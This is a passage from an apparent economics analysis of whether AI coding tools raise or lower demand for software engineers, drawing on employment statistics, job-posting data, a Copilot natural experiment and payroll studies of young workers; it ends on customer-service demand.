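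Store data also miss programs that people make for themselves, such as Schmidt's single-user tools.

### Software for use inside companies

The most promising market for a Jevons effect is software that companies write for their own use, such as the programs that Rutt's manufacturer, which keeps its schedule on a whiteboard, cannot yet afford. These studies cover that market least, and Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that their data leave out software for businesses and for internal use.

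Microsoft's records suggest that the researchers' search of public projects in November 2025 identified only 24 per cent of the people using GitHub's autonomous agent. The rest most likely worked only on private code, which includes nearly all the programs that companies write for themselves.

Chen and Stratton do observe private code, at hundreds of companies, and the finished tasks in their data include work on internal programs. A closed task shows that the code went live, but not whether anyone used it or what it was worth. Jellyfish suggests that many companies have used AI for low-risk jobs such as old bug reports and maintenance, and that engineers have used the time saved to test more thoroughly and tidy up old code. Some of this is latent demand, since the companies had wanted the work done and had gone without it, but customers may see no new features as a result.

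The small tools that METR's staff made for themselves are also latent demand, and Kwa's argument about them shows how little such demand can be worth. He reasons that people would make such a tool only if the time it took was as well spent as time on their main work. AI makes them less than 25 times faster at these jobs, so the tool must be worth at least 4 per cent as much as ordinary code that would have taken as long to write by hand. A company with many such projects could keep engineers busy with them, but only while AI is fast enough to make such low-value work worth an engineer's salary.

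Jellyfish's customers have engineering teams large enough to be worth monitoring. If Rutt's manufacturer, which has no engineers, replaced its whiteboard with a scheduling program, that program would not appear in an app store, a public GitHub project or Jellyfish's records.

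## Employment and job openings for software engineers

National employment statistics count software engineers by occupation, whoever employs them, so they include engineers whose work doesn't appear in app stores or public code. Bessen used these statistics in March 2026 to argue that AI has not reduced demand for software developers. The United States had a record 2.5 million developers in February, over 400,000 more than when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Bessen calculates that software output per developer, adjusted for price changes, grew 3.9 per cent a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025. Jobs still grew because total output rose faster, at about 9.3 per cent a year.

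If output rises 9.3 per cent in a year while each developer produces 6.0 per cent more, firms need 3.1 per cent more developers (1.093 divided by 1.06). But Bessen gives no dates for the 9.3 per cent, and it does not fit the years since 2022. The number of developers grew from about 2.1 million to 2.5 million in three and a quarter years, or about 5.5 per cent a year. If productivity grew 6.0 per cent a year over that period, output must have grown nearly 12 per cent a year.

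The 9.3 per cent figure fits the whole period from 2003 to 2025 better. Productivity rose 150 per cent over those 22 years, or about 4.3 per cent a year, which would allow the number of developers to grow by nearly 5 per cent a year. If so, software output has grown faster since 2022, which would support Bessen's argument.

### Why growing output does not settle the question

Bessen measures productivity as output per developer, so output must grow faster than productivity whenever the number of developers rises. Comparing the two growth rates restates the growth in jobs without explaining it. Bessen attributes that growth to elastic demand.

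We cannot conclude from the totals that the price elasticity, e, is above 1, because other things may also have raised demand. In Bessen's model, with wages steady, jobs grow each year by roughly g + (e − 1) × a, where a is productivity growth and g is the rate at which demand would have grown at constant prices. If jobs grow by 5.5 per cent a year and productivity by 6.0 per cent, e depends on g as follows.

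| Growth in demand at unchanged prices, per year | Implied price elasticity |
|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 1.9 |
| 2.5 per cent | 1.5 |
| 5.5 per cent | 1.0 |
| 8 per cent | 0.6 |

Rising incomes might account for two or three points of g, since richer customers and bigger companies buy more software at any price. The AI investment boom may account for more. Crane and Soto (2026), economists at the US Federal Reserve, estimate in *AI and Coder Employment* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together employ fewer than 15,000 people. Multiplying 15,000 by six to cover start-ups and the AI groups at larger firms gives 90,000, which is less than 2 per cent of Americans who write code for a living but more than a fifth of Bessen's 400,000 additional developers. That fifth is an upper limit on AI firms' contribution, because many of their staff are not programmers and some were in their jobs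 before 2022. However, it leaves out engineers whom ordinary companies hired to add AI to their products.

Statisticians calculate real output by dividing sales by an index of software prices. If the index shows prices falling two percentage points a year too fast, productivity would have grown by 4 per cent a year since 2022, about the same as before. The error would not affect the count of developers, so jobs would still have grown, but the evidence that AI had sped up developers' work would disappear. Bessen cites other research that found comparable price declines, and calls the three years of recent data "only suggestive".

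Bessen also argues that if a 150 per cent rise in productivity did not put developers out of work, a 50 per cent rise from AI should not either. This comparison is weakened by the speed of the change, since a 50 per cent gain would take more than ten years at the pace of 2003 to 2022, and AI might deliver it in three. Crane and Soto expect elastic demand to appear more in the long run than in the short run, because businesses need time to adapt and develop new products. Employment could therefore fall for some years even if the elasticity is above 1.

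### A wider count of people who code

Crane and Soto counted a larger group and reached a less favourable result. They selected the occupations for which programming is most important, according to ratings in a Labor Department database. These "coders" include software developers, computer programmers, web developers, database administrators and some scientists. They made up 3.7 per cent of the workforce in 2022, or about 5.7 million people.

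Coder employment grew by 4.9 per cent a year before ChatGPT's release and by about 1 per cent a year afterwards. Growth fell from 6.1 per cent to roughly zero in industries where more than a tenth of the staff are coders, and from 3.9 to 1.9 per cent in other industries.

At 1 per cent growth a year, the number of coders would have risen by fewer than 200,000 since late 2022. If the number of developers Bessen counts rose by 400,000, measured the same way, the other coding occupations together lost about 200,000 jobs. Some of those losses may be real and some may only reflect changed job titles, but coding occupations as a whole have grown much more slowly than the number of developers, which is at a record high.

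Crane and Soto then tried to separate a shock to coders from a slump in the industries that employ them. They calculated how many coders there would have been if coders had kept a constant share of each industry's staff as the industry grew or shrank. Relative to this benchmark, coder employment growth was 3.2 percentage points a year lower after ChatGPT's release than before, a shortfall of about 500,000 jobs over three years. They ran the same test on the occupations least exposed to AI and mostly found no significant change.

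The researchers warn against treating the 3.2 points as a simple effect of AI. When they made their group of coders a quarter larger or smaller, about half the estimates lost statistical significance, though nearly all were still negative. Many of the people missing from coding jobs would have found work in other occupations. Firms may also have slowed hiring before AI helped, because they expected it to.

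The benchmark also removes some of the extra demand that Jevons's argument predicts. If cheaper code let software firms sell more and hire more staff of every kind, the benchmark would rise too, and coders would merely appear to lag behind their colleagues. The 3.2 points are therefore good evidence that firms use fewer coders relative to other staff, but they do not measure the effect of AI on total coding work. The raw slowdown from 4.9 to 1 per cent includes any extra demand, along with everything else that changed in 2022.

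Pay has held up better than hiring. Crane and Soto saw no break in coders' average wages in 2022, and concluded that the main effect was on the number of coders. But average pay can hold steady even when individual engineers' pay falls, because the average rises if firms keep their experienced engineers and take on fewer beginners.

### The hiring surge and interest rates

Job openings respond to changes in demand faster than employment does. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, publishes a daily index of job postings, set to 100 on 1 February 2020. Pallás (2026), in *Good Night, and Good Luck*, compared the index for American software jobs with the dates of AI releases. Postings peaked on 28 February 2022 at 2.3 times their pre-pandemic level, nine months before ChatGPT's release, and had fallen 39 per cent by the time it came out. That was 53 per cent of their total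 fall. These figures imply a low point of about 60 on the index.

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates on 16 March 2022, two weeks after the peak, and took them from 0.08 to 5.33 per cent in about a year and a half. Software is sensitive to interest rates because a company pays its engineers now and earns the return later. Suppose a project costs $900,000 today and will bring in $1 million in five years. The project is worth doing at an interest rate near zero. At 5 per cent, that $1 million is worth only about $784,000 today, so the company drops the project and does not hire the engineers.

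Other things changed at the same time. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, when people spent more of their time and money online, and spending moved back offline as economies reopened. From 2022, American companies also had to spread the deduction for developers' salaries over five years, so a firm that spent everything it earned on developers owed tax as if it had made a profit. Congress restored the immediate deduction in July 2025. Crane and Soto cite one study in which the five-year rule reduced research spending and another, covering more firms and years, in which it did not.

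Crane and Soto's payroll figures show how sharply the industry turned.

| Growth in all jobs, per cent a year | Before Covid | February 2020 to October 2022 | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All private employers | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Industries with many coders | 3.8 | 4.7 | −1.0 |
| Computer systems design | 3.3 | 3.9 | −1.3 |
| Software publishers | 8.8 | 10.4 | 0.1 |

Other researchers have found the same timing across many occupations. In a study reviewed by Brookings, the Washington think tank, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that postings fell further in occupations more exposed to AI, but that the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They argue that rising interest rates fit the dates better than language models do. Frank and colleagues reached similar results. Brookings adds that exposed occupations also differ from others in how far employers over-hired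 and how easily people can work from home, so comparing occupations by exposure may also pick up the effects of those differences.

Interest rates explain 2022 well but the following years less well. Crane and Soto found that the gap between coders and their benchmark widened significantly only in the middle of 2024, more than two years after the first rate rise, when AI tools had become much better. Higher rates should also hurt everyone at a software firm, but their comparison shows coders losing ground to colleagues in the same industries. This argument is not conclusive, because a firm that over-hired engineers in 2021 would later cut back on engineers in particular. A statistical test also dated the break to June 2022, before ChatGPT, though Crane and Soto suspect that it failed to separate the end of the pandemic from the arrival of AI.

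### The rebound since 2025

Software postings have since recovered part of the loss. Indeed Hiring Lab reported in July 2026 that they had risen almost 15 per cent since Anthropic launched Claude Code in late February 2025, while postings for all jobs fell 7 per cent. Pallás, using data to 9 October, found a 28 per cent rise since May 2025. Occupations more exposed to AI, which had lost the most postings since 2022, generally rebounded the most. Software's share of postings has also grown in most of the large economies Indeed examined, but not in Germany or France.

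Demand for engineers has risen just as coding agents have arrived, which is consistent with a Jevons effect. Indeed calls the timing a coincidence that "cannot be ignored", while noting that correlation is not causation. The rebound started from a very low level, and in June software postings were still 27.5 per cent below February 2020. The restored tax deduction came early in the recovery and may have helped it. Jobs with AI in the title made up 37 per cent of the increase and senior roles 71 per cent, and the two groups overlap. Some of the AI jobs probably exist because companies are building AI products, which raises demand for engineers even if software gets no cheaper.

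Newer figures from technology companies are weaker. In November, Rachitsky's *State of the tech job market* (2026) reported data from TrueUp, which tracks openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide. Engineering openings grew 29 per cent through 2024, 15 per cent through 2025 and 2.5 per cent in the past year, and were below their March level.

The two series can both be right, because Indeed counts postings by all kinds of US employers and TrueUp counts only those at technology firms. Rachitsky also found that openings for product managers, who decide what a product should do, had grown 56 per cent since the start of 2023, compared with 43 per cent for engineers. The difference is modest, but it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that deciding what to build becomes the scarcer skill as code gets cheaper.

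Job openings have become a poor guide to hiring. Rachitsky's second source, Live Data Technologies, tracks people's job changes and counted about 113,000 software engineers hired in the United States between May 2025 and April 2026. Hires have fallen every year since their 2022 peak of 239,000. From January 2024, openings rose 44 per cent while hires fell 17 per cent, which Rachitsky takes to mean that good engineers are getting harder to hire. But the openings are counted worldwide, not just in the United States, so some of the new posts may be abroad. Some openings are also not real, and the recruiting-software company Greenhouse estimated that employers never filled 18 to 22 per cent of the jobs posted on its platform.

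The Live Data figure must also miss many hires. The number of developers Bessen reports grew by more than 120,000 a year, and employers would have had to hire more people than that, because they also had to replace developers who left. The figure is a better guide to whether hiring rose or fell than to how many people were hired.

Neti (2026), in *Are Software Engineers Being Replaced by AI?*, reports more optimistic figures and attributes them to the Jevons paradox. At 8,600 companies that use the pay-data firm Pave, engineers rose from 19.3 per cent of new hires in late 2023 to 22.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. The companies could still have hired fewer engineers than before if their total hiring fell by more than about 15 per cent over that period.

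### Fewer recruits, and growth outside the technology industry

Hiring can halve while employment falls only slightly. If a firm has 100 engineers and ten leave each year, it can shrink by 3 per cent a year by recruiting seven people instead of ten, which cuts hiring by 30 per cent without layoffs. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that firms prefer to shrink this way because firing people is expensive and loses the knowledge that makes AI useful, while ordinary turnover achieves the same reduction in a few years.

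The payroll data fit that account. Total employment in computer systems design, the contracting industry that employs about a third of American coders, fell 5 per cent from its peak of 2.48 million in March 2023 to 2.36 million in September 2026, according to the official figures Pallás cites. Software postings fell by more than 70 per cent from peak to trough.

The number of developers can still rise while tech companies cut back, because many developers work in other industries. Two monthly analyses from CompTIA, which sells certifications for technology workers, show this split. *Technology occupations grow across US economy despite staffing pullback at tech companies* (2026) covers August, and *Technology workforce grows outside the tech sector* (2026), published on 4 December, finds that the split continued in November, with hiring activity well ahead of a year earlier. Growth at banks,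 manufacturers and hospitals fits the Jevons paradox, since those firms have the longest lists of programs they could not afford. The growth could also come from companies employing engineers directly for work they used to give to contractors, which would move jobs without adding any.

CompTIA's broader numbers describe a tight market for technology workers, a group that includes support staff and network engineers as well as developers.

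| United States | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment in technology occupations | 3.3 per cent | 2.8 per cent |
| Unemployment in all occupations | 4.4 per cent | 4.3 per cent |
| Active technology job postings | nearly 380,000 | about 603,000 |

The December column comes from CompTIA, and the July column from a Chinese trade report on CompTIA's data, CBINEWS's *美国就业市场整体下滑，但科技行业逆势增岗，软件开发岗最多* (2026). Employers usually advertise less in December, so the rise in postings overstates the improvement. Employment in technology occupations fell by about 26,000 in July. That is only 0.4 per cent of the 6.6 million people employed in them, and monthly survey estimates often move by that much.

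Low unemployment among software engineers is limited evidence of demand for them, because the figure excludes engineers who gave up and moved to other occupations, such as teaching, and graduates who never got a first programming job. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. This comparison has the same limitation.

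### The missing white-collar jobs

Software engineers have done better than office workers in general. In February, the Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026) reported that finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services had lost jobs since late 2022 even though their output kept growing. It attributed the losses to the correction of pandemic over-hiring, streamlining and automation.

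The institute followed up in November with *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a report on entry to office careers written with RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. According to Irwin and Brown (2026) in *1m+ missing jobs*, the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept to its 2005 to 2019 trend. The number has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. They list AI as a possible cause, alongside higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring surge.

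Relative to past trends, employment appears to have fallen further short in coding than in white-collar work as a whole. The white-collar shortfall is about 4.5 per cent of the expected total, while Crane and Soto estimate a shortfall of 500,000 coders, nearly 9 per cent of the total they expected. But coding had been growing much faster, so it had more room to slow down, and the two estimates use different benchmarks.

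Crane and Soto also compared growth across industries before and after 2020, and found that fast-growing industries generally slowed somewhat. After allowing for that tendency, they found that total employment in industries with many coders was exactly where they would have expected it to be by July 2025, although it was below a straight-line projection from the 2010s. This result covers everyone those industries employ, so it does not explain why coders make up a falling share of their staff.

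## Hiring at firms that adopted coding assistants, and the prospects of junior engineers

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, by Lindsey Raymond of MIT and Eleanor Dillon of Microsoft Research (updated November 2026), found that firms hired fewer technical staff after adopting GitHub Copilot. The decline was mainly in junior jobs that involve a lot of coding. Microsoft, Dillon's employer, owns GitHub. National statistics cannot show how hiring changes when a firm adopts a coding assistant, because they combine firms that rely on AI with firms that barely use it.

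### Contract dates as a natural experiment

Firms that bought Copilot were already larger, faster-growing and more technical than other firms before Copilot existed, so comparing the two groups would be misleading. Raymond and Dillon needed something that led some firms to buy earlier but was unrelated to their hiring plans.

Raymond and Dillon studied 5,414 firms that already paid GitHub to store their code and manage changes to it. These firms employ 45 million people worldwide, including 38 per cent of American programmers. Developers at companies of this size cannot install new software for themselves, because lawyers, security specialists and purchasing staff must approve it. Those people meet GitHub's sales staff at scheduled contract reviews, which are a convenient time to add a product. Raymond and Dillon took each firm's next review date from GitHub's records for December 2022, a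 month before Copilot for companies went on sale. They then used difference-in-differences to compare firms that had reached their review with firms still waiting for one.

The review dates affected purchases. A year after its review, a firm was 19.3 percentage points more likely to have bought Copilot than a firm still waiting for one. Before their review, about 4 per cent of firms without Copilot bought it each month, and the rate jumped in the month of the review. Firms with early review dates were larger on average, because GitHub's sales teams had signed up their biggest customers early in the calendar year. However, allowing for different trends by firm size and sector changed the hiring estimate by less than one percentage point.

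A year after the review, firms were hiring 7.6 per cent fewer technical staff (eight kinds of engineer and developer) each month than firms still waiting. They also advertised 14 per cent fewer technical jobs but filled them just as quickly, which suggests they wanted fewer people and did not simply struggle to find them. Departures did not rise noticeably, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than about 12 per cent.

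The 7.6 per cent fall is an average across all the reviewed firms, but the review changed the decision to buy Copilot at only about one in five. If the review did not affect hiring at the other firms, hiring at that fifth must have fallen by much more. On this assumption, Raymond and Dillon estimate that buying Copilot cut quarterly technical hiring by 29 per cent at firms that bought it because of the review. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 61 per cent to a rise of 9 per cent. Because this range includes zero, the evidence that reviews reduced hiring is stronger than the evidence on how much Copilot reduced it.

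In slides from July, the same researchers put the fall at 36 per cent, with an interval that excluded zero. That was a monthly estimate, and the equivalent figure in November is 34 per cent, so the result has changed less than it appears from the two headlines.

Raymond and Dillon also tested other explanations. Firms might reset their budgets when they review a contract, but reviews held before Copilot existed had no effect on hiring. A company-wide hiring freeze should have affected accountants too, but firms hired as many accountants after their reviews as before.

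### Which engineers firms stopped hiring

To see where the cuts fell, Raymond and Dillon used an AI model and LinkedIn job descriptions from 2018 to 2022 to estimate how much of each job was the kind of coding Copilot helps with. The share was 47 per cent for software engineers, 36 per cent for application developers, 33 per cent for data engineers and 22 per cent for engineers who test software. For infrastructure, cybersecurity, systems and design engineers, it ranged from 19 down to 5 per cent.

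Junior workers here are those in the bottom two of seven seniority levels, which include interns, trainees and people early in their careers. The definition is fairly broad, since the average junior software engineer had graduated 4.8 years earlier, compared with 8.7 years for the average experienced engineer.

Firms cut hiring for junior jobs that involved a lot of coding. Neither seniority nor the amount of coding predicted the cuts on its own. Among firms that bought Copilot because of the review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 per cent. The estimates for experienced software engineers (down 15 per cent) and for systems and infrastructure engineers (up 24 per cent) were too imprecise to distinguish from no change.

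These firms still hired beginners, but a smaller share of them for code-heavy roles. Before Copilot, 72 per cent of their junior technical recruits went into the four most code-heavy roles, and the estimates imply that Copilot reduced this to 52 per cent. Some people who would have become junior programmers may therefore have taken related jobs, although the increases in hiring for those jobs are uncertain.

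Firms also became choosier about senior recruits. Experienced software engineers hired after the review had about 1.3 more years of experience, and the share with a master's degree or doctorate was 4.7 percentage points higher. Firms hired about 13 per cent fewer experienced engineers from outside, while the number they moved into such posts internally did not change significantly. The researchers found no sign that firms had moved the work to India, the most common offshore location for these companies, but their estimates for India were very imprecise.

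These results seem to contradict the trials in which novices gained most from AI tools. Raymond and Dillon suggest that junior coding work is easy to separate from the rest of a team's work. A senior engineer can describe a small programming task, hand it over and check the result, whether a beginner or Copilot does it. The senior's own coding is harder to separate from designing the system and being responsible for it. A tool can therefore make beginners much faster and still make the firm less inclined to hire them.

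### Why the study cannot measure the Jevons effect

Raymond and Dillon express a firm's need for any group of workers as

L = m × T / a

where T is the total amount of software work the firm does, m is the share it gives to that group, and a is the amount of work each member completes. Copilot can affect all of them. It may increase T, because cheaper software makes more projects worth doing. This is the scale effect, on which Jevons's argument relies. It may also lower m for juniors if senior engineers use it to write code they would once have delegated. Finally, it may raise a, so that the firm needs fewer people for the same work.

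The researchers can observe employment, but not the amount of software work, the juniors' share of it, or their productivity. Suppose junior engineers become 20 per cent more productive and the firm needs 22 per cent fewer of them. Its software work could have grown by 10 per cent while the juniors' share of it fell by 15 per cent, or by 40 per cent while their share fell by a third. Both cases produce the same employment records, but demand for software responded far more strongly in the second.

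The scale effect raises the need for junior and senior engineers at the same firm equally, so comparing the two groups cannot measure it. The comparison does show that the gap between them came from reallocating work or from different productivity gains.

If the estimates are right, any growth in software work at these firms was too small to prevent a fall in hiring within a year. That is evidence against a quick Jevons effect on jobs at large companies. A slower one remains possible, since new projects need budgets and approval, while a manager can leave a vacancy unfilled immediately. Some managers may have stopped hiring because they expected Copilot to save more labour than it did. Like the trials of AI tools, the study does not capture any extra demand that reaches both of the groups it compares.

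Raymond and Dillon's data end in June 2025, before most companies used coding agents, so their estimates describe firms' first response to a tool that mostly completed code and answered questions about it. They think agents might replace more junior work and affect more senior engineers. Firms might also respond differently once they have had time to find new uses for cheap software.

### How hiring can fall while headcount holds steady

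Several other studies have found that firms adopting AI employed at least as many people as before. This is partly because a cut in hiring changes total headcount only slightly. The average firm in Raymond and Dillon's sample had 823 technical staff and hired 17.7 a month. A 7.6 per cent cut in hiring means about 1.35 fewer recruits a month, or 16 a year, which is 2 per cent of the technical workforce. They estimated that technical headcount fell by 1.6 per cent after a year, too small a change to distinguish from none. Chen and Stratton found no detectable effect on employment, which is compatible with this, since their estimates could not rule out a loss of several per cent of engineers.

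Comparisons between adopters and other firms have a more serious problem, which Raymond and Dillon demonstrate by applying such methods to their own data.

| Method | Technical hiring | Technical headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm before and after it bought Copilot | down 5.1 per cent | up 1.8 per cent |
| Buyers against non-buyers, before and after ChatGPT | down 10.1 per cent | up 6.7 per cent |
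| Firms after their contract review against firms still waiting | down 7.6 per cent | no clear change |

Firms that later bought Copilot had hired unusually fast in 2021. Their hiring therefore had further to fall, but their headcount stayed high because the people they had recruited were still there. A researcher could conclude that AI destroys jobs or that it creates them, depending on whether they looked only at hiring or only at headcount.

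*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), the most optimistic recent study, measured adoption differently, by firms' spending on AI. It linked payments to AI companies, recorded by the business-spending processor Ramp, with employment records for 21,559 American firms from January 2021 to February 2026. A firm counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three consecutive months. Among the third of adopters that spent the most per employee in those months, headcount rose by 10.2 per cent and entry-level headcount by 12 per cent over the first two years, relative to similar firms that had not yet adopted. The other two-thirds showed no significant change.

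The 12 per cent figure is the best available evidence that some firms expand and still hire beginners. Entry-level jobs grew slightly faster than the total, so beginners at these firms at least kept their share of employment. Jobs grew in engineering, sales, administration and customer service, although the growth came mainly from information businesses.

Doubts remain about whether AI caused the growth. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* questions the result because the heavy spenders paid an average of only $33 a month per employee. At that rate, a firm of 100 people would spend about $40,000 a year, probably less than the cost of one extra engineer, yet the Ramp study associates that spending with ten extra employees. It is easier to believe that growing firms also buy AI. Kharazian and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by comparing adopters only with firms that adopted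 later and spent at a similar rate. But a firm may start paying for AI when it expects to expand, and their method cannot rule that out. Raymond and Dillon's use of review dates can, so their study deserves more weight on cause and effect. The Ramp study does cover smaller companies, though, and several months in which agents were available.

A large Danish study reviewed by SIEPR, the Stanford policy institute, linked workers' use of AI to records from their employers. It found that AI changed which tasks people did and how they spent their time, but not their employment, hours or earnings.

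### Young workers in American payrolls

The best-known evidence on beginners comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. It follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that ADP served continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

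Total employment grew in every group of occupations, so the study gives no sign of general job losses from AI. But between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people in the exposed occupations therefore had 19 per cent fewer jobs than if they had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

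Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen substantially by the July update of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which tracks ADP data each month. It had fallen modestly in the next-youngest groups and grown among older developers. Among customer service staff, employment had fallen for those up to age 30 and grown for older staff.

As at the firms in the Copilot study, the change came from hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers in exposed occupations were leaving their jobs less often, but employers were recruiting far fewer of them. Young workers' starting pay did not vary noticeably with their occupation's exposure to AI. The data cover only base pay and exclude bonuses and shares, which are an important part of pay in software.

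The researchers drew on records of how people use Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations in which users mainly hand over whole tasks from those in which they mainly work with the AI. Young people's employment fell more where users commonly handed over tasks. There was no such decline where they mainly worked with the AI, and this collaborative use was associated with slightly faster job growth among workers over 40.

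Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) also found, from American résumés and job advertisements, that fewer people were entering entry-level jobs. They described generative AI as "seniority-biased", meaning that it favours experienced workers over beginners.

The recent rebound in software postings has also favoured experienced people, with senior roles making up 71 per cent of it. Indeed Hiring Lab concludes that employers want experienced people who can work with AI, and that software jobs as a whole may not be recovering. Because the rebound came as coding agents spread, it may be a better guide than the Copilot study to how agents affect hiring. If it is a Jevons effect, beginners have so far benefited little from it.

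### Interest rates and other explanations

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), economists at Google, argue that interest rates explain both the fall in job postings and the loss of young people's jobs, and that AI arrived too late to be the cause. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that occupations exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and has little exposure to AI.

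Their August revision tested this and other explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. The table shows how much worse employment of workers aged 22 to 25 did in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and June 2026.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
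| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points, not statistically significant |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap on this test. The test is imperfect because its measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, while software firms may react to rates differently. But the gap has kept widening since rates peaked, which is hard to explain by rates alone.

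Education matters much more, since adjusting for it halves the gap. If graduates have struggled for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is better. But if AI affects graduates most because it is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The data cannot show which explanation is right. Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6 per cent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR.

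Brynjolfsson and colleagues conceded part of the objection about timing. When they also controlled for firm-wide changes, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, so at least some of the earlier fall probably had other causes. Their sample is not nationally representative either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in a large official survey. For professional, information and financial services, the two sources agreed closely, at 23 and 21 points. These industries matter most for software, so the national discrepancy is less of a problem for engineers than for young workers in general.

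The Copilot study accounts for interest rates more directly by comparing firms on the same dates, when all of them faced the same rates. Its records show technical hiring starting to fall in March 2022, just as job postings did. Firms that never bought Copilot cut their monthly hiring from 2.7 to 1.8 per cent of technical staff between the start of 2022 and the end of 2024.

Raymond and Dillon estimated how much Copilot could have contributed to the fall in quarterly technical hiring, from 55.3 people per firm in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024. Copilot accounts for about a fifth of the decline if it affected only firms that bought it because of their review, and about half if every buyer cut hiring by as much as those firms did. Interest rates and AI both seem to have reduced the hiring of engineers, and the Copilot study is the better evidence for AI's role.

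### Who will train the next senior engineers

Firms hire beginners partly for the work they do now and partly for the engineers they will become. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, which people can learn from books and courses, from tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and working with experienced colleagues. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, while experienced workers did better in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge. If AI supplies codified knowledge cheaply, beginners have less to offer employers, yet they can acquire tacit knowledge only by getting a job.

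Brynjolfsson and colleagues draw on theoretical work by Ide and by Garicano and Rayo, in which AI takes over the routine, easily checked tasks that used to justify hiring beginners and makes experienced staff more productive. For example, suppose a beginner costs a firm $150,000 a year in pay and colleagues' time, and does work worth $130,000 a year for the first two years. The firm invests $40,000 over those two years, which it can recover once the engineer's work is worth more than their salary. If AI can do $60,000 of that annual work at almost no cost, the beginner's contribution drops to $70,000 a year and the investment rises to $160,000.

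A firm recovers the money it spends training an engineer only if the engineer stays. A competitor that spent nothing on training can offer a trained engineer a higher salary, so each firm would rather hire engineers trained elsewhere. Garicano calls this the AI Becker problem, after the economist Gary Becker, who analysed how firms and workers share the cost of training. Beginners could bear more of the cost by accepting lower pay, but few could afford a cut of $60,000 a year.

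A shortage of senior engineers would take years to appear. Imagine a profession of 1,000 engineers in which people spend five years as juniors and 30 as seniors. About 29 people enter and 29 retire each year, and there are 143 juniors and 857 seniors. If every employer cut junior hiring by 40 per cent, the number of seniors would not change for five years, because the people already in training would still be promoted. It would then fall by about 11 a year, leaving 7 per cent fewer seniors ten years after the cut. Employers who noticed at that point would need another five years to train replacements.

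Large firms may already be adding to the problem. Raymond and Dillon found that these firms have hired fewer experienced engineers from outside but have not cut internal moves into those posts, so they depend more on people they already employ. They are also hiring fewer juniors they could later promote.

There are reasons to doubt that a serious shortage will follow. AI can shorten training, as suggested replies did for new service agents. If it halved the training period in the example above, the firm's investment would be $80,000, still twice what it was before AI. AI could shorten training less in programming, since there is evidence that coding agents can leave their users with a poorer understanding of the code. A strong Jevons effect would also make training more profitable by raising senior engineers' pay, and firms that found good seniors scarce would have a reason to start training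 again. Raymond and Dillon think employers may rebalance in this way.

AI might also learn to do senior work before the missing juniors would have become seniors. Firms would then have been right to train fewer people, but this would be bad for the whole profession. Employers have to decide now how many juniors to train, and the right number depends on how fast AI improves over the next five to ten years, about the time it takes for a graduate to become an experienced engineer.

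New jobs for beginners could come from firms that have never employed an engineer, such as Rutt's manufacturer with its whiteboard. A graduate with an AI agent may be able to build a scheduling program that once needed a small team. But such a firm has no senior engineer to notice the graduate's mistakes, so it may prefer to pay an experienced person for a few days a month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite early research suggesting that start-ups built around AI employ fewer and more senior people. They also warn that ADP's payroll data include few very small firms, so their study may miss beginners who found work there.

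## Whether easier customer service brings more contacts

Customers spend mostly time and effort, rather than money, to get service, so AI can raise demand for it only if it makes getting help quicker or easier.

### What a contact costs the customer

Campbell and Frei (2009), in *Cost Structure, Customer Profitability, and Retention Implications of Self-Service Distribution Channels*, point out that self-service technology reduces what the company spends on each enquiry and saves the customer a journey or a wait. Customers may then contact the company so much more often that its total costs rise.

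Tom Eggemeier, the chief executive of Zendesk, says easier service has led him to contact companies about ten times in a week, more than in the whole previous year (Tutova, 2026, *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service*). His technology chief, Adrian McDermott, told The Stack, a technology news site, that use of customer service grew "probably 5x" when the telephone replaced visits in person. Both men sell service software, and McDermott's figure is a guess. The telephone is also a poor precedent for jobs, because staff had to answer every extra call.

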